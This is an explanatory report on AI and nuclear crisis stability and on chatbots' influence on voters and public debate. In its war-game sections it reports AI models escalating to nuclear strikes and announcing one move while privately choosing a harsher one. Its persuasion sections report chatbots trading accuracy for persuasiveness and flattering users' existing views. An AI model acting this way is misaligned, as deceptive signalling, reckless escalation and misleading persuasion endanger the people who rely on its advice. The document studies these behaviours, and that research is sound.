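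*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense, though work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continues. The department is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and used it for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. A crisis between nuclear powers might well start with conventional forces, so AI could influence its course without being connected to NC3.

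AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons why governments are unlikely to let a machine decide on a launch. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy could manipulate the information it receives. Militaries also have little need for it. AI helps armies find and hit thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, but nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose them in advance. Above all, leaders do not want to give up the most important decision they could make. In China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control.

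The point about leaders is convincing for peacetime, but less so for a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand because it feared such an attack, although even that system left the last step to a person. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons left so little time to retaliate.

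The AI Frontiers essay also doubts that a leader would blindly follow a model's advice. But advice can still influence a leader who doesn't follow it blindly, because someone has to decide which assessments and options the leader sees. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an early example, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

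### Payne's simulated crises

The best-known evidence on how current models reason about nuclear crises comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London. It reports on a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a fear that the enemy was about to strike first.

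In each turn, both models went through three steps:

1. They assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and their own abilities.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced a move and privately chose one, which could be different.

Both moves then took effect at the same time. The models picked them from 30 options adapted from the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Each option had a numerical value that the models could not see.

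| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats, including a test explosion |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear attacks |
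| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war against the capital and other cities |

Payne's games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would raise its move by up to three rungs. Only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of moves. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back down. After a move at rung 125 or above, the opponent chose a lower rung next time in only a quarter of cases. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it mostly went further than announced.

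Deadlines made a large difference to how GPT-5.2 played. Nine games were open-ended, and the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. Twelve others had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and reached rung 450 in only 17% of open-ended play. Under a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that rung every time. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons, and won with a tactical strike.

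A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently in another. But some of the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the government, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The deadline limited the number of moves without reducing the time the models had to think about each one, so it is more like a leader's last chance to avoid defeat than like having ten minutes to interpret an alarm.

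### What the 95% figure counts

Most news reports about the study featured the number 95%, but they differed on what it measured. Payne uses it in one passage for the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning a move at 125 or above, and in another for the share that involved tactical nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives only the second meaning. The AI Frontiers essay says the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which could suggest that they did so in 95% of their decisions.

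Both of Payne's statements could be correct, since 95% corresponds to 20 of the 21 games in each case. His results for each model fit the figure for signalling, as 41 of the 42 players (two per game) reached the signalling level.

The figure for nuclear use is less reliable. Payne counted any game in which a player reached 450 or higher, but the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game could be counted without a player using a weapon. The count also seems to include accidents. Payne's totals list two all-out nuclear wars for GPT-5.2, but it chose 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about a feared first strike. The safest reading is that at least one side reached 450 or above in nearly every game, by choice or by accident.

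The scoring may also have encouraged escalation. The side on the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game in outright victory. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. The score counted territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. A model that treated the exercise as a game to win therefore had good reason to escalate, even if it might advise a real president differently.

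### Do other tests find the same thing?

A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. In August 2026, researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and Scale AI released 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on these scenarios, varying the wording and the country the model was advising. Each model answered the resulting 9,514 questions five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

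Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the model recommended one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

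Payne's results differ partly because his 95% figure is a share of games, not of individual moves. His games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. Payne's deadlines, stakes and scoring may explain much of the remaining gap.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often changed their answers. All five attempts at the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some attempts and something milder in others, so two officials who asked the same model the same question could get very different advice. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of the differences between countries may reflect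 real policies. For example, the models cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences in the prompt that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had smaller effects, at most eight percentage points.

The language a model reasons in can have a larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision at the end of a fictional contest over resources. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expected to win and whose enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

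When its side was already winning and didn't need to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was already winning. The other five models, each from a different company, launched in most runs in every language.

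Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without either instruction it had launched in 40%, so the seemingly neutral instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate. Launching was the winning move by design, and the prompt presented the decision as a board game, so the experiment is better evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording and language than of how often they would advise a real attack. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs here, though it had been the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games.

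*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the rules of such games may cause the escalation. League and Dawson, analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and describe their moves in their own words. The players avoided war when they set their own aims. They also avoided it when Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. But they used nuclear weapons when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

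League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their result is more a reason to doubt earlier conclusions than a finding in its own right. Unlike Payne's games, theirs let the models choose their own aims and did not give them a menu of options. They say they do not know which difference mattered, and propose running a few hundred games with a single model to separate the two. Other writers blame the training data, which contains a lot of Cold War writing about coercion and much less about how crises calm down.

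If goals turn out to be the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because real governments have goals in a crisis and an official who asks a model for advice is likely to state them. None of these tests measured whether a person who received a model's recommendation became more willing to escalate, and people might reject advice that struck them as reckless. Jensen and colleagues report that in a war game about the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than the national security experts who played it, but that game had no nuclear options.

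### How officials respond to a rival's AI

People may also escalate because of the other side's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a fictional country, Green, in a dispute with Purple, a nuclear-armed rival threatening Green's ally. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups that differed only in what they were told about Purple's AI. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and intelligence services, and the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Over three rounds, Purple followed a script that moved from a diplomatic crisis to limited strikes and then to wide conventional attacks that hit Green's early-warning radars.

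The two groups behaved alike in most respects. Both combined diplomacy with economic and military pressure and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war. But in the first round, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose more medium-strength moves to test it. These made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the other group. In the last round they also responded with significantly stronger conventional attacks, reasoning that a hard blow might end the fighting sooner. Nobody in either group crossed the nuclear threshold.

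CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, and presents the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The games cannot support such a broad claim. Purple had AI in both groups, so the comparison shows the effect of not knowing how a rival uses AI, not the effect of AI itself. The games also had 29 players who discussed their choices together, so a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The finding about uncertainty is more useful, because it suggests that secrecy about military AI could prompt the kind of probing that leads to escalation.

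The players also raised other dangers. Some feared that Purple's warning software would mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack, yet they wanted the flights to see what Purple was doing. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated information and giving worse advice. Some wanted to disrupt the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down, but an attack on those systems might look like the start of a first strike.

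Some players in crisis games escalate further when they have a technical advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many of the players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. As AI makes hacking easier, more governments may face this temptation.

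### Automated threats

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. Schelling compared a nuclear confrontation to two drivers heading towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can then swerve. An automated launch system could work the same way, since it would retaliate even if doing so were suicidal.

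Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with surveys about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened a nuclear attack if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other AI would launch a weapon automatically when it detected a NATO attack.

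| Participants | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it reduce support for defying Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British adults, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 British adults, February 2024, with milder wording | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

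Members of parliament put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimate when the threat was automated, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

The results are uneven, but they suggest that a reckless government might gain some advantage from automation. The advantage would probably be smaller in reality, because a real opponent could suspect a bluff, whereas in the experiment British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was switched on. The researchers do not recommend such systems, which could turn a sensor fault into a nuclear attack. In the first survey, automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear use by 13 percentage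 points, though members of parliament saw no clear difference.

### Why a better alarm can be more dangerous

AI is more likely to help detect an attack than to order one. Even a very accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm every 100,000 days. Over a million days one would expect a single attack and ten false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

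(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, so that there is one every million days, the chance rises to about 50%.

| One false alarm every | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 0.1% |
| 100,000 days | 9% |
| 1,000,000 days | 50% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack. Cold War systems were probably much less reliable than the ones in the example. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came less than four years after the American one that woke Brzezinski in 1980. The Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors.

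Officers in Petrov's position may find it harder to doubt a warning from a more accurate system. Suppose a government would retaliate on warning only if it thought the alarm was at least 30% likely to be real. It would wait after every alarm from the older system in the example, but retaliate after every alarm from the improved one, and half of those launches would be mistakes. False alarms would be ten times rarer, but each one would now start a war. A tenfold cut in false alarms reduces mistaken launches only if people become less than ten times as likely to act on each one.

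It is reasonable to trust an alarm more when it has become more reliable, but automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine more than its record justifies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) warns that people who misjudge what AI can do may rely on it too much. Officials could easily make this mistake with a nuclear warning system, because its record is so short and they cannot test it on real nuclear attacks. A system that gave a false alarm once every 10,000 days on average would still have about a 69% chance of running for ten years without one, so it could seem more reliable than it was.

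A crisis makes an alarm harder to judge. If the daily chance of an attack rose to one in 10,000, an alarm from the older system would be real about 91% of the time. But leaders may wrongly believe that the danger has risen that far. They would then treat an alarm as about 91% likely to be real when the chance was still only 9%.

A second, independent source of evidence would help far more than a modest improvement to the first. If another system with the same error rates also reported an attack, the chance that both were wrong would be about one in 10,000, provided the two systems fail for different reasons. Two sets of sensors that sent their data through the same AI model might make the same mistake, and officials would then see two warnings that came from one error.

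### Less time to decide, or more

The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI also gives leaders less time to decide by improving weapons. NC3 systems have traditionally given leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, can manoeuvre around sensors and so come much closer before anyone detects them, although they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. The essay estimates that this leaves leaders less than ten minutes, and it attributes part of the weapons' ability to AI-enabled navigation and control.

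People under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas that come up. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, but had time to reject them later. Missiles from a nearby submarine could already leave leaders with too little time to do this, so AI is not the main reason they might have to decide so quickly.

AI could also give leaders more time. It can search large amounts of sensor data much faster than people can, so a real attack might become clear several minutes earlier, and an operator might find the cause of a false alarm before it reached the president. Fewer missed attacks would also make a surprise strike less tempting. Schwartz and Horowitz note that even writers who favour these uses, such as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, want a person to make every decision about using nuclear weapons.

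CSIS adds that an algorithm trained on past crises might have a calming effect. Wars are rare and reconnaissance flights are common, so it would probably treat additional flights as routine. Similarly, in one of Payne's games about a feared first strike, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence was only moderately reliable, though it escalated later. An adviser that expects false alarms could help a frightened official, but it could also be slow to recognise a real attack, and it would have no examples of nuclear war to help it learn the difference.

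How much leaders benefit from this depends on how they use the minutes they gain. A government that fears losing its missiles may use faster analysis to launch sooner. One that is confident its submarines would survive can wait for proof that a warhead has exploded, even if the alarm looks convincing.

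## Does AI weaken citizens' ability to judge for themselves?

Voters, like presidents and generals, may take advice from AI models. By October 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, and 8% of all adults said they were using them to find information about that year's midterm elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Four in ten of that 8%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

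*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which AI could make societies worse at forming accurate beliefs. It can persuade and manipulate people. It encourages cognitive offloading, in which people hand over thinking they used to do themselves. It also creates feedback loops, in which people and models learn from each other until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. Yang and colleagues think the three probably amplify one another. The best evidence concerns persuasion, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of people.

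### How chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 issues, using a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a model that argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid. In a typical version of the experiment, opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than in a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written.

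Of the eight strategies tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

Tailoring arguments to the listener mattered much less than many people had feared. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did better in online debates when it knew basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics. But in the much larger British study, personal information added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. Neither study tested an assistant that had talked with its user for years.

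Factual claims were persuasive even when they were wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive versions tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the source of the models' persuasiveness, since a model told to invent facts persuaded people no better.

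In one of the training methods, a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A campaign that chose its chatbot purely for persuasiveness could therefore spread more falsehoods unintentionally. This is a structural risk on a small scale, because competition for votes would reward the less accurate chatbot.

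In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could also change people's views of candidates. Participants talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the American experiment had 2,306 participants and that the median conversation took about six minutes. Conversations about policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump.

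The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters. About one in ten participants there switched to the chatbot's candidate when asked how they would vote that day, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, thought this was probably because right-leaning material on the internet tends to be less accurate.

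AI is more persuasive than even skilled people in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching.

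The same experiments suggest that people are bad at judging claims that come quickly. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely. Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants may have taken a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, although a longer list is also more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing.

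Persuasion can improve people's beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Their chatbot responded to the specific evidence each believer found convincing, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who changes their mind because of good evidence is using their judgement. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a persuasive chatbot helps or harms people depends largely on what someone has told it to argue for.

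Most of the effect fades, as follow-up surveys found:

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| AI on British policy issues, 2025 study | 9.4 points in a typical version | 36% to 42% of the effect after one month (GPT-4o only) |
| AI on American candidates, 2024 election | 2.3 to 4 points | About a third of the effect after one month |
| AI on British policy issues, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
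| Human persuaders, 2026 study | 7.3 points | No detectable effect after 5 to 10 months |

In research on persuasion, a single conversation rarely has an effect that is still measurable ten months later. But two points on a 100-point scale is a small change, and someone who wanted a larger one would probably have to talk to the same people repeatedly.

### Why the effects may not carry over to elections

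Political scientists have good reason to doubt that any new medium will swing elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that a short conversation with a chatbot was about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. This is less impressive than it sounds because the advertisements had so little effect.

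People also have to receive a message before they can accept it, and the experiments measured only acceptance. Researchers recruited people through online survey sites, paid them and had them talk to a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning, accounting for both exposure and acceptance. They concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, because traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

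A campaign in the 2026 midterms suggests how much the first step matters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used an AI chatbot to text voters. His campaign told CBS News that it had sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. If one in 25 of them changed their voting intention, as in the American experiment, the campaign would have gained about 16 supporters. If only a third of that effect lasted a month, it would have kept about five.

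This rough calculation could be wrong in either direction. People who text back may already have made up their minds, or they may be unusually open to discussion. Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots for Democrats, said that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, much longer than in the experiments. The firm had sent over three million texts, leading to more than 35,000 conversations. At the same rates, those conversations would change about 1,400 people's intentions across all its campaigns, and fewer than 500 would still be changed a month later. Numbers like these could decide a very close race, but most races are not that close.

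A change of opinion also does not always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by nearly 20 percentage points, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behaviour. In another of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased donations to Save the Children by three times as much as professional fundraisers did, although participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

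Finally, the experiments gave a chatbot to only one side. In an election both parties can buy one, and their efforts may partly cancel out. The technology would still not be harmless, because neither side could safely stop using it while its opponent continued. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then pass to the companies that supply the models, since they can decide which positions their models can be used to promote.

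### What chatbots told voters in 2026

People start conversations with general-purpose chatbots themselves, so the chatbots do not have to find an audience. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He explained his principles, raised issues himself and asked how the candidates compared, so he wasn't trying to avoid thinking about politics. Nobody had told ChatGPT to support a side, so we can infer little from the persuasion experiments about how such a conversation would affect him.

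CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton study in which 160 users in five states with close Senate races put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts in the last days before the vote. Each user asked every question four times, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, not shown the memory setting, then rated the answers for political slant.

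With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by an additional 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average answer from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. The researchers repeated the test with 167 users a week after the election, and CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a slightly weaker lean of 0.08, which could be due to chance. ChatGPT therefore seems to have shifted its answers only slightly towards its users' politics.

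A larger change, unrelated to memory, came after the election. Before it, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Afterwards, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it recommended a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. It also stopped citing Democracy Works, a nonpartisan source of voting information that had appeared in 78% of its earlier voting advice. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense of the questions. Either way, the change shows how much voters depend on rules that a company sets and outsiders can only infer.

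The chatbots recommended candidates more readily in longer conversations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports on a Yale study in which about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly discussed the midterms with one in their own way. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The Princeton questions also mentioned what the user cared about, but they were scripted. Tests with scripted questions may therefore miss much of the advice people get.

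Neither university measured whether anyone voted differently as a result. The evidence from 2026 shows that chatbots gave some voters political advice and few Americans had asked for any. It does not show that this advice changed the outcome of an election, or that it left the people who took it worse informed than a leaflet or television advertisement would have.

### Handing over the thinking

People have long saved mental effort by writing things down or using calculators, but a chatbot can also weigh evidence and reach a conclusion for them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes assisted offloading, in which AI supplies reasons and comparisons that the user then thinks about, from automated offloading, in which AI does more to form the belief. Asking a chatbot where two candidates stand on housing is assisted offloading, while asking which one to vote for and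 accepting the answer is automated offloading. A belief taken from AI can also become the basis for others. For example, someone who accepts a chatbot's claim that crime is rising may later use it to judge a mayor, a budget and a police chief.

People who stop practising a skill may lose it, and then be unable to tell when AI is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which people who often used AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking. The study found a correlation, so the explanation may instead be that people who dislike analytical work use AI more. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking some people, chosen at random, to do without AI for a year and then testing everyone's reasoning.

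Voters relied on others long before AI. Few people read bills, and many follow a party, a newspaper or a well-informed friend. A chatbot that sets out both candidates' positions might leave a voter better informed than these do. But voters can see from a party label whose side the advice is on, and other parties offer competing advice. A chatbot presents itself as neutral, and its users usually cannot find out how its developer trained it or why it chose certain sources. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a user may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

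Misplaced confidence can do practical harm. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran in October 2026. About 14% of chatbots' answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of these questions. Anthropic, its developer, objected that some of the tests used developer access, where certain safeguards may not have been active, but the researchers said they had found comparable results on the website.

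Chatbots were more reliable on some subjects that people often get wrong. According to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), the Brennan Center for Justice found that chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about elections even when testers insisted, although 32.5% of their answers contained at least one factual error. Someone who believes such theories might benefit from trusting chatbots more, but someone looking up a registration deadline should check the answer against another source. Good judgement about AI partly means knowing when to trust it, and people who also rely on chatbots to check claims have no easy way to learn this. Pew found that 71% of those who used chatbots for the election were using them to check claims they had seen elsewhere.

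### Narrower arguments and firmer beliefs

Reliance on the same few models could narrow public debate even if nobody tries to persuade anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this narrowing belief homogenisation. Developers train their models on much of the same text and adjust them in similar ways, so the models tend to give similar answers. People repeat these answers in conversation and in print, and later models learn from the published text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI already writes all or part of about 9% of new American newspaper articles.

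A result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 helps explain why variety matters. Suppose 101 voters face a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel out. Suppose instead that they all ask the same model, which is right 90% of the time, and accept its answer. Each voter is now much more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, and no voter disagrees when it is wrong.

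Real voters were never independent of one another, though. If all 101 had previously relied on one newspaper that was right 60% of the time, switching to the model would be an improvement. Many political questions also have no correct answer, but people still need a range of views on them, for example to notice whose interests a policy would harm. The effect of shared models therefore depends on what they replace. They would probably do more harm in a country with many independent newspapers and associations than in one where most people already heard the same broadcasts.

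Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn of belief reinforcement, a feedback loop between a user and a flattering assistant. These conversations are private, so nobody else is there to object. Users also contribute through the questions they ask. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people looking up political topics sought confirmation of their views more often with AI-powered search than with ordinary search.

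A simple model shows when such a loop matters. Suppose that whenever a user's view shifts by one point, the assistant's next answers change enough to move it by another *g* points in the same direction. After many rounds, the original shift grows to

1 / (1 − *g*) points.

A shift of one point grows to only 1.1 points if *g* is 0.1, but to 10 points if *g* is 0.9. The Princeton audit measured only half of this loop, how much a user's politics influence the answers, and found a small effect. It didn't measure how much such slightly slanted answers influence the user. The persuasion experiments don't measure that either, because their models argued openly for one side. The small lean suggests that *g* was low for ChatGPT in 2026, but *g* could rise as assistants learn more about their users, or if companies compete to please them.

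AI can make people think more alike and also push them apart. Suppose ten neighbours disagree about a new road, five for it and five against, and each has a different reason drawn from their own life. All of them ask a chatbot to help them make their case. It gives the supporters the same three arguments and the opponents a different three. The neighbourhood now has six arguments instead of ten, and both sides feel surer of their position. Something a neighbour knew from experience, such as where children cross, may have dropped out of the discussion.

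Different models could also divide people in a new way. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study in which researchers made two models name a preferred candidate in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%, and they agreed on fewer than one race in ten. The test used developer access and barred the models from refusing, whereas the ordinary apps at first declined to answer the same question. But ChatGPT also searched more for healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration and crime. If people chose their chatbot by its politics, as many choose a television channel, each group might rarely encounter the other's arguments.

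Yang and colleagues think homogenisation is already happening and fragmentation is only a possibility. Neither is easy to confirm for a whole society. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, but they cannot give AI to one country and withhold it from an identical one. They would have to track the range of arguments in public debate over years when parties, social media and the news business were also changing. The best opportunity may come when AI features reach countries at different times, for example if an assistant gains long-term memory in one country months before another, but researchers would need to start measuring beliefs in both countries beforehand.

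## Can institutions still hear citizens and answer to them?

Citizens need ways to influence government between elections. AI could weaken that influence in three ways. Machine-written messages may crowd out those from citizens, officials may rely on software whose decisions nobody can check, and governments may come to need their citizens less. The first two have already happened in some places, often with technology much simpler than today's AI, while the third is mostly a forecast.

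### How effort filtered public comments

Before an American federal agency finishes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment, and respond to the significant comments. Most proposals attract little attention. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, covers ten randomly chosen tax proposals. One drew 11,050 comments, and none of the others drew more than 129.

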